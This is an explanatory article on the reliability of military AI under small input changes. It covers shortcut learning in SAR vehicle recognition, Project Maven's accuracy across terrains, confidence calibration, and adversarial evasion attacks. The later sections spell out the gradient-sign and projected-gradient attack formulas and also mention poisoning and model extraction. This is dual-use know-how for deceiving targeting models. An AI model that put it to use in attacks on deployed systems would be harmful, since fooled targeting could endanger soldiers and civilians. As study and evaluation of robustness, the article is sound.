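# Adversarial attacks on military AI, and how its reliability under small input changes is assessed

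## What does it mean for a military AI system to fail under a small change?

Armed forces use machine learning to find targets, steer vehicles, sort intelligence and answer questions in plain language. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. It can be right nearly all the time on its developers' test data and then fail when the input differs slightly, such as when there is snow on a hull, a new camera angle or a pattern painted by an opponent. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that is meant to cause such a failure. Researchers had shown by 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, according to *SABER*, a
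description by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of its programme for testing battlefield AI against attack.

### What the models do

Image recognition is the most familiar use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that commanders now get new satellite images in minutes instead of hours, with target detections included, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Radar images need their own models. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the microwaves that objects scatter back, so it works day and night. In June 2026, the satellite company ICEYE and the Danish armed forces tested decoys against SAR. According to ICEYE's own account, *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, the exercise produced data for refining its automatic target recognition, the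 software that identifies objects in SAR images.

The US military sorts intelligence with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges data streams for commanders. Officials said the system had over 100,000 users, twice the number in January, and had played a part in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures measure use and speed but not how often the software was right.

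In an early example of AI in vehicle navigation, an algorithm ran the sensors and navigation systems of a U-2 spy plane in 2020 while the pilot flew the plane (National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). DARPA plans to assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers the language-model assistants ChatGPT and Grok to three million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). An official said the portal had more than two million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

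### From examples to a decision

A drone flying along a tree line photographs a tank. The photograph is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel, or three if it is in colour. A classifier is a mathematical function that turns those numbers into a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tank", "lorry" and "empty ground". The scores also depend on adjustable numbers inside the function, called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

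Training sets the function's parameters. People label a large collection of pictures, and the training program runs the pictures through the function, compares the scores with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. The loss on one picture is often −ln *p*, where *p* is the score, between 0 and 1, for the correct label. A tank picture with a score of 0.9 for "tank" has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, makes the adjustments and repeats the process until results on a separate batch of pictures stop improving. This procedure lowers the *average* loss but does not limit the error on the worst picture.

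Object detection is harder, because a photograph may contain three tanks, a barn and a lot of forest. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a score. For training, people draw a box around every tank, and the loss adds the errors in position and label. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if the area shared by its box and the hand-drawn one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

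To turn a model's scores into decisions, somebody must set a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Suppose the drone delivers 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a tank, and at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags 90 of the tanks and 99 of the 9,900 empty tiles. Its recall, the share of real tanks that it flags, is 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of flags that are real tanks, is only 48 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8 it might flag 70 tanks and 10 empty tiles, which raises precision to 88 per cent but misses 30 tanks. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides these errors. It is 98.9 per cent at the lower threshold, while a program that always answered "no tank" would reach 99 per cent. The Department of Defense makes the same point with an imaginary terrorism predictor that is 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless because it always answers no.

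The choice of threshold is therefore as much a military question as a technical one. A threshold also turns a gradual change in the score into an abrupt change in the decision. If the threshold is 0.5, a tank that scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next goes from marked to unmarked, though the picture has hardly changed.

Developers cannot measure a model's error rate in a battle that has not happened, so they set aside part of their labelled pictures, typically 10 to 30 per cent, keep them out of training and test the finished model on them. The share of these unaltered pictures that the model gets right is its clean accuracy. If the test pictures and the battlefield pictures come from the same source in the same proportions, the error rate on the test set estimates the error rate on the battlefield. With 1,000 test pictures and a result of 95 per cent, the usual margin of error is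 about 1.4 percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation in which pictures were selected for the test. It does not account for a valley where no one took training pictures, or for an enemy who has every reason to make the battlefield differ from the test set.

### Noise, shift, perturbation and decoys

Suppose the model misses the tank. There are at least four possible reasons, and people often run them together.

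Random noise is, for example, the grain that a camera sensor adds in poor light, or a few values that a bad radio link scrambles. It is unrelated to the model's weaknesses, and its effects on the score largely cancel out across thousands of pixels. Natural shift is a difference between training and operating conditions that nobody designed, such as snow when all the training pictures were taken in summer. Unlike noise, this shift is systematic. Snow covers every tank in the valley, so taking a second photograph does not help.

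A deliberate perturbation is a change that an opponent chooses for its effect on the model. It may be as faint as sensor noise, but its many small alterations push the model's score in the same direction instead of cancelling out. An input altered this way so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Ordinary deception, which armies have long practised with nets, smoke and inflatable tanks, works on a human analyst looking at the same picture.

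Official usage also draws the line at whether a human analyst would be fooled. The Department of Defense uses the term "adversarial instances" and notes that computer-vision specialists apply it mostly to camouflage and stick-on patterns that confound a trained model without confusing human vision. Where the line falls depends on the sensor. ICEYE points out that a decoy that passes for a tank to the eye can look like something else in a SAR image, which reflects material, geometry and internal structure. The Danish exercise therefore used metal decoys built to scatter microwaves as the real vehicle does.

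The distinction between decoys and computed perturbations also matters for weighing evidence. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at these false targets, and the firing revealed the positions of its own guns. The exercise is good evidence that decoys still work against a force with AI, but it is hardly any evidence about computed perturbations, since a force without AI might have fired at the same decoys.

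### How small is "small"?

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. If the picture is a list of numbers *x* and the perturbation is a list δ of the same length, the altered picture is *x* + δ. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ in one of three ways. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

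The rules can disagree wildly. Here are two changes to a grey picture of the tank, 100 pixels by 100, with brightness from 0 to 255:

| Change | Largest change to any pixel | Total squared change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 2 steps lighter or darker | 2 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| One pixel altered by 200 steps | 200 | 40,000 | 1 |

The two changes are equal in total squared change. The second is a hundred times bigger when measured by the largest change to any single pixel, but ten thousand times smaller when measured by the number of pixels changed. An attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, as measured by the rule the tester has chosen. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to ε" is therefore meaningless unless it also states the rule.

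None of the three rules matches what a person would notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values, some of them greatly, and no one would see the difference. A printed patch on the turret changes few pixels, but it changes them a lot and is plainly visible. Snow exceeds any limit that researchers would call small. The rules are popular because they make the mathematics manageable, and they suit attacks that edit the image file better than attacks that use paint.

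### Two senses of robustness

The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that technical communities define "robustness" differently. Some mean that the output stays the same when the input *x* changes by any small amount δ within a set budget. Others mean that worst-case performance is acceptable, so the largest error across all mission conditions stays within what the commander can tolerate. The guidebook's certification pages and glossary use "robustness" only for worst-case performance and classify sudden jumps in output as "brittleness". When someone claims that a system is robust, readers therefore need to know which of the two properties was tested.

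A model can be insensitive to small input changes and still be wrong. A program that always answers "no tank" never changes its answer, but it misses every tank. A more realistic example is a detector trained on summer pictures that labels every snow-covered tank a boulder. It still answers "boulder" if someone brightens the picture, adds grain or alters any handful of pixels.

A system can also be brittle and still be acceptable for its task. For example, a detector that estimates a tank's position would ordinarily be called brittle if changing a few pixels could shift its error from 2 metres to 8. But if the estimate is used only to point a second camera with a field of view 100 metres across, and the error never exceeds 10 metres, the detector's worst case is acceptable. The same error may be unacceptable if the detector is used to aim a weapon.

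Much of the research reports robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on how much the picture may change. This measure combines elements of both ideas. Testers search for the worst case, but only among small changes to each test picture, and the snow is too large a change to be included.

### The model and the system

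An AI-enabled military system includes the model, the camera, the data link, the software that turns a box in a picture into a map position, and the people who act on that position. The National Academies distinguish three levels: an element, such as a target-detection algorithm; an independent system that combines elements with other components, such as Project Maven; and a "joint cognitive system", such as a pilot and an aircraft, where neither can do the job alone. Testing gets harder at each level because new failures occur in the connections between the parts.

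So a robust model does not guarantee a robust system. The detector may mark the tank correctly in rain, in snow and under attack, but a clock error in the drone may put the mark at the wrong location. The data link may deliver the mark ten minutes late, or an operator who has seen forty false alarms that morning may dismiss it. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these failures.

A brittle model can still be part of a reliable system. The Department of Defense notes that a model sometimes performs worst in conditions that are rare in operations, and designers can add a simpler fallback for when the model is unreliable. Checking several frames can also help. If the detector misses the tank in one frame out of ten, and the misses are independent, it will miss the tank in five frames running only once in 100,000 tries. That estimate is roughly right for sensor noise, which differs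 from frame to frame. But snow and paint are the same in every frame, so a detector that misses the tank once will probably miss it all five times, and checking more frames does little to help in the cases that matter most here.

### The attacker and the meaning of counter-AI

Counter-AI refers to techniques that deceive or degrade an opponent's AI. The defender's problem is to detect them and limit the damage. DARPA uses the term for the tools of its planned red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. Chinese military writers use the term more broadly. According to Defense One, they divide the target into data, algorithms and computing power, and the methods include coatings that change a vehicle's radar and heat signature, corrupted training examples, and missile strikes on data centres. Tests of a model's robustness don't measure its vulnerability to missile strikes.

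Three facts about the attacker largely determine which attacks on the model itself are possible. One is the attacker's goal. The tank's owner may want the model to miss the tank, or to label it as a lorry in particular, which is usually harder. The owner may also want the model to report tanks in a hundred empty fields, so that the operators stop trusting it. Some attackers want information about the model or its data instead of an error. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes attacks of both kinds on a hypothetical model for identifying enemy armoured vehicles. Reverse engineering and inference extract information, while poisoning corrupts the training data and evasion alters the input to the finished model.

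Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which input changes will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Enemies in the field often can't see even those, though capturing a drone that runs the model could quickly give them access to the outputs.

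The last factor is the attacker's access. The Department of Defense distinguishes cyberattacks on the model, by insiders or outsiders, from manipulation of the environment. An attacker inside the data link can set each pixel exactly, while someone standing beside a tank can only change the tank, and that change must still work despite distance, weather, camera angle and any processing by the drone's software before the image reaches the model. A test that assumes full knowledge of the model and control of every pixel is useful because it is severe, but it doesn't represent a tank crew that has only paint and doesn't know what software the drone uses.

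## Why do systems that test well fail when conditions change slightly?

Snow, a new camera or a different flight path can make a detector fail even when no enemy is involved. Engineers call it brittleness when performance falls sharply because conditions differ slightly from those expected. The main cause is that training lowers the average loss on the training pictures, and a model can achieve this by using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the object.

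A system can test well by learning what researchers call a shortcut, a rule that works on the test data but fails when conditions change. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 pictures of tanks, 900 of them on sand, and 1,000 pictures of lorries, 900 of them on tarmac. A model could ignore the vehicles, answer "tank" for sand and "lorry" for tarmac, and be right 90 per cent of the time. It would score the same on pictures held back from that collection if they contained sand and tarmac in the same proportions. In a valley where 900 of 1,000 tanks were on tarmac and 900 of 1,000 lorries were on sand, the same rule would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

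### Recognising vehicles with the vehicles removed

Real models take shortcuts of this kind. For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for recognising vehicles in SAR images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99 per cent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Radar researchers had warned of the problem in 2004 and 2005.

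A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicles removed, Shaya's network scored 63.3 per cent on it, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes:

| What the network was shown | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
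|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes the network did better without the background than with it, so relying on the background now hurt its performance. But the background explains only part of the drop, since the network given only the square around the vehicle still lost 64 points. Some of that loss may also come from the ground inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide. The typical vehicle's box was only 45 pixels wide, so most of the square was not vehicle.

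A change in viewpoint can also reduce accuracy. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down at the target, and it changes the shadows and the parts of the vehicle that reflect most strongly. When Shaya's networks trained on only one angle, they scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Accuracy on the same vehicles averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45.

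Sensors also add patterns to the images they record. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on heat images from collections other than the one used to train them. On one collection, false detections rose from 3 per cent of all detections to 76 per cent. Some cameras also print text on the image, and where the text overlapped a drone, the detector's box included the letters. The collections differed in scenery and camera position as well as in sensor, so the increase is not due to the sensor alone.

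An ordinary held-out test misses all this because it shares the training set's places, angles and cameras. It may even contain near-copies of training images, since two images of one vehicle from slightly different directions are almost the same. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) criticises the field's reliance on single accuracy figures that do not assess how well a model generalises.

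### Why military data make this worse

If a carmaker's detector fails in fog, the company can send out more cars in fog to collect data, but armed forces often can't do the equivalent. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, points out that pedestrians are easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. The military may have many overhead images of a target and almost none from the side, because nobody needed the side view before.

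A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, but the images that do exist may be unusable. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, inherited several years of footage that its team could not connect to current systems, the journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China. Military volunteers labelled images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them. When the team wanted to build a submarine-hunting model, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

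Equipment on both sides also changes. A drone boat with one lens loses track of its target when spray hits the glass, and a tank that has lost its turret no longer looks like the tanks in the training set.

Developers can fill some gaps in training data with simulated images, but these also differ from real ones. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a study from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Inkawhich (2025) adapted one model to the ten MSTAR vehicles. It scored 99.4 per cent on real test images when trained on real radar images, but 72.4 per cent when trained only on simulated ones.

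### The missile detector

Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known military example in December 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting viewpoint. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

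The headline's 90 per cent, which has led to some confusion, describes the program's confidence under the new conditions: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said. That could mean that its scores averaged 0.9, or that nine answers in ten scored above some threshold. Simpson gave no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions, so the case is not a measured fall from 90 to 25 per cent.

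The case also doesn't isolate a cause, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson blamed the training data, which fits Shaya's results on viewpoint, but the number of images and the definition of a correct answer are unpublished. The case is weak evidence of how large such a failure can be, but it is more useful as an example of a program whose operators got no warning from its scores.

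### Why the score stays high

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. For example, nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 should be right. Developers can check this on test pictures and correct the scores if necessary, but the correction holds only while conditions stay the same.

A typical classifier can give a high score to the wrong label when the object in the picture is not on its list, because the scores only rank the listed labels against each other. The model computes a raw number *z* for each label, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1 by dividing *e* to the power of each *z* by the sum of those powers. Raw numbers of 6 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "empty ground" give "tank" a score of 0.98. If a snow-covered boulder matches every label less well and produces 5, 1 and 0, "tank" still scores 0.98, because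 the differences between the raw numbers are unchanged. The score does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set.

Training also keeps pushing up the score for the correct label after the model gets the training pictures right, because the loss −ln *p* keeps falling as that score, *p*, approaches 1. A model that depends on a shortcut can then give a very high score wherever the shortcut appears.

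Operators raise the score threshold to discard doubtful detections, but this gives little protection against false detections with high scores. One that scores 0.9 still passes a threshold of 0.8. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warn that such systems still give guidance when no known pattern applies. One alternative is to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Jane Pinelis, of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, described a test that computes how far an input lies from everything in the training data, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

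### Project Maven by terrain and weather

Project Maven has the fullest public record of a military vision system moving between environments, though most of that record traces back to one reporter, Bloomberg's Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026. The Economist and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) both take their figures from that book. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, credits its figures to Bloomberg.

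| Place and period | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, between 2018 and 2021 | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, before the Ukraine deployment | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks in several kinds of imagery, published April 2024 | About 60%; 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | York |

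These figures aren't directly comparable. The Somalia figure measures precision, while the tank figures seem closer to recall. "Success" could mean either, and none of the figures comes with a number of test images. Still, performance consistently drops when conditions change, and the explanations are plausible. In the Philippines the background was green jungle instead of yellow ground, and in Ukraine the images included snow and wrecked tanks.

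*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

The table reflects past performance better than current performance. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, reports dramatic improvement since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. However, its baseline assessment concerned how few staff a targeting cell needed, and CSIS gives no newer accuracy figures, so the public cannot tell how much of the gap between terrains remains.

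### The mission mix and drift

A system can also perform worse in use than in testing even when it encounters no new conditions. A detector might be right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent in snow. If snow makes up 10 per cent of the test set, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 per cent. On a winter mission with 80 per cent snow, it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51 per cent. The detector's accuracy in each kind of weather is the same in both cases, but each additional ten percentage points of snow lowers its overall accuracy by 5.5 points.

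Testers can prevent this surprise by reporting each condition separately, so that a commander can reweight the results to match the forecast. But results for rarer conditions are less precise, because they come from fewer pictures. If 10 per cent of a 1,000-picture test set shows snow, the 40 per cent result for snow comes from only 100 pictures, and its margin of error is nearly ten percentage points either way. If the set contains no snow, the commander has no snow result to use.

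The same arithmetic explains drift, a loss of accuracy after fielding as conditions move away from those in the training and test data. If the detector enters service in autumn, with 10 per cent snow, its accuracy will fall from 89.5 to 51 per cent by midwinter. Drift occurs because the seasons, sensors and targets change while the model's parameters stay fixed. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes drift as algorithms becoming less accurate with use, but use itself does not cause the loss.

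Some drift changes the right answer. When one army captures another's tanks, a picture of an enemy tank may now show a friendly one. Battlefields also fill with wrecks, and Maven's models could not tell tanks with their turrets blown off from intact ones, so they were no use for assessing damage. The Maven figures are single measurements from different places, so they can't show how fast one model declined. Monitoring can reveal drift, and retraining can correct it. Pinelis told the National Academies' workshop in June 2022 that testers should put much of their emphasis on learning after a system enters service.

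### Do larger pretrained models close the gap?

Developers now often start with a large model already trained on a huge general dataset and adapt it to their task with a smaller labelled set. They hope the broader training makes the model less dependent on any one background or camera. How well this works depends heavily on the sensor.

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on aerial and satellite pictures altered by twelve simulated disturbances, such as haze, blur and rotation. The most accurate model at classifying scenes scored 97.4 per cent on clean pictures, an average of 91.8 per cent on disturbed ones, and 71.0 per cent on those with motion blur. That model had trained on pictures paired with text. Models that had trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures lost between 12 and 29 points. The larger versions of two text-trained models lost less than the smaller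 ones when classifying whole scenes, but more when labelling every pixel. All the altered pictures came from familiar collections, which makes the test easier than one using pictures of a new country.

Radar images differ greatly from the photographs on which most large models are trained. Inkawhich first tested such models without adapting them, giving each ATRNet-STAR radar image the label of the training image it most resembled. In new scenes, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was 6.3 per cent accurate and one with 86 million was 6.2 per cent accurate. Fully adapting the smaller model to labelled radar images raised its accuracy to 99 per cent in familiar conditions, but to only 24.3 per cent in new scenes.

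Inkawhich's best result in new scenes was 47.6 per cent, from a model that had also trained on 68,000 unlabelled images from the same collection. The familiar-conditions and new-scene tests divide the same 97,375 images differently, and by subtraction, at least three-fifths of the new-scene test images must have been among the 68,000. Without training on those unlabelled images, the best score was 27.1 per cent. An air force could gain in the same way by photographing a valley in advance, but that would prepare the model for a known place, and the score is weak evidence of how well it would do in an unknown one.

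Pretraining on radar images also failed to stop a model from using the background to identify vehicles. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, with a network pretrained on photographs. The two scored nearly the same on whole images in familiar conditions, but SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicles were removed, so it was extracting more information from the ground.

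Results on infrared (heat) images are also poor. *Thermal-Det* (2026) found that large detectors trained on colour images did not transfer reliably to infrared. On one difficult dataset, two of them had an average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, of 0.081 and 0.048. A new method trained on simulated infrared images scored highest, at 0.096, which is still very low. Adapting a colour detector to real infrared images helps in familiar conditions, but *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that it often makes the detector less robust in unfamiliar ones. *ThermEval* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Adaptation brought them close to human performance on several tasks, but they remained too unreliable for real use.

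### Does more data solve the problem?

There is good evidence that additional training data helps. In 2022 the Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the models, and detection scores began to recover. Inkawhich found that adding ATRNet-STAR's unlabelled pictures of civilian vehicles to a model's pretraining raised its accuracy on MSTAR's military vehicles by 15 points when all the labelled training images were simulated, and concluded that even unlabelled data is very valuable.

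But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Among the models Inkawhich tested without altering them, one pretrained on about 500 million satellite photographs did worse on radar images than a model of the same size pretrained on web pictures. The web collection was over three times larger, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that images are not relevant just because they were taken from space. Jatho and Kroll note that training on one kind of image distortion can bring a model up to human performance on that distortion without improving it on any other. Although the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, Manson reports that accuracy in detecting ships is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

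Shaya separated the effects of quantity and variety in training images by giving every network 230 images of each vehicle type and changing only the angles they came from. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, accuracy averaged 57.9 per cent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. Spreading a fixed number of images over more angles left fewer at the angle that mattered most. Many more images at every angle might change the result, but Shaya did not test this.

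Adding varied training images for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the others. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested them at 60 degrees, where accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Shaya then gave 30 of the 40 vehicle types training images at both angles, keeping the total per type the same. Accuracy on the ten types without images at 60 degrees fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network mislabelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. The steep angle had become a shortcut for identifying those 30 types. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted only labels and did not measure confidence scores.

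This matters for rare targets because an army will have many images of common vehicles from a new sensor long before it has any of the enemy's newest launcher. Until then, the model may misidentify the launcher as a vehicle it already recognizes. Shaya suggests a precaution that doesn't require a better model. The radar's angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the nearest angle on file for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

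## How can a change too small to notice make a model wrong?

An attacker can deliberately cause the same failures that snow and new cameras cause by accident. The attacker calculates which changes affect the model's scores most, and can make those changes too faint for an analyst to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first showed this for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that a leading classifier had recognised correctly until the classifier labelled them ostriches. The changes averaged less than two brightness steps on a scale of 255.

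### The attacker's problem

During training, the pictures stay fixed and the training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. In an evasion attack, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the problem in this form:

maximise L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

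Here L is the loss, θ is the model's parameters and *y* is the correct label of the picture *x*. The condition means that the perturbation δ can change each pixel by at most the budget ε. Other attacks instead look for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues took this approach, and *DeepFool* (2015) defines a model's robustness at a given picture as the size of that smallest change.

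The attacker can't try every possible δ, so they use calculus. Each pixel has a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇ₓL. A white-box attacker can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, using about as much computation as one training step on one picture.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

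*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, *x*, *y*))

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value that falls outside the valid brightness range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. To get a specific wrong label, the attacker replaces *y* with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

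In a test on handwritten digits, the method could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. It made one network misread 89.4 per cent of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, though people could still read the digits easily.

Slopes change as the picture changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

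*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *x*ₜ is the picture after *t* steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can rise to 0.53 in three steps. It then stays there unless its slope changes sign.

An attack is stronger when it takes several small steps instead of one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, to resist attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1 per cent after a one-step attack, 50.0 per cent after seven small steps and 45.8 per cent after twenty. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, and the final losses clustered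 tightly. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find a much more damaging change, though it does not rule out isolated exceptions.

An altered picture can raise a model's loss without changing the label it chooses, because the loss depends only on the correct label's score. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example with ten labels in *SDM*. One altered picture cut the correct label's score to 30 per cent, but the rest was spread across the other labels and none scored higher. A second left the correct label at 35 per cent, a lower loss, but fooled the model by raising one wrong label to 57 per cent. Their attack therefore widens the gap between the highest-scoring wrong label and the correct one. They describe projected gradient descent and its variants as almost the universal benchmark for robustness.

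Ordinary training still gives almost no protection. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran a 100-step attack on two CIFAR-10 models with the same design. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures:

| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
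|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 steps in 255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 steps in 255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

### Why noise is so much weaker

A very simple model shows why the attack works. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is positive. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel may change by 0.03, or about 8 steps on a 0–255 scale.

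Each pixel can then move the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. An attacker who darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3, because every change pushes the score down. If the direction is random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel. The score then typically moves by the square root of the number of pixels times the change from one pixel, or 100 × 0.0003 = 0.03.

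Suppose the score starts at 2.2, which the usual formula for two labels, 1/(1 + *e*^−score), converts to a probability of 0.90 for "tank". The aligned change lowers the probability to 0.31, while the random change typically leaves it between 0.897 and 0.903. The most extreme of a million random changes would move the score by only about 0.15. An aligned change moves the score further than a typical random change by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels, which is 100 here and would be 1,000 for a million pixels.

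Real networks show the same contrast between random and computed changes. The digit-reading networks of Szegedy and colleagues misread about 2 per cent of unaltered test pictures and 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of pictures with random noise. Computed changes about as large as the noise made each network misread every picture. When much stronger noise made the digits hard for people to read, 51 per cent of the pictures were still classified correctly.

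Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist attack. A detector that handles a given level of sensor noise may fail against a computed change a hundred times smaller. Training on noisy images does not solve this problem. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, networks trained with two kinds of noise still misread 86 and 90 per cent of attacked digits, compared with 18 per cent after adversarial training.

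### Are networks too close to linear?

Researchers agree on how to find adversarial examples but not on why they exist. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks fail for the same reason as the simple model above. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and tiny changes to thousands of inputs add up in a nearly linear function.

Two experiments gave good evidence that models are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. The one-step attack raised the error rate of a purely linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A deep network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of step sizes in the same direction, as expected if it is nearly linear.

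Later tests contradict the strict version of this idea. Common networks often consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its one-step adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient.

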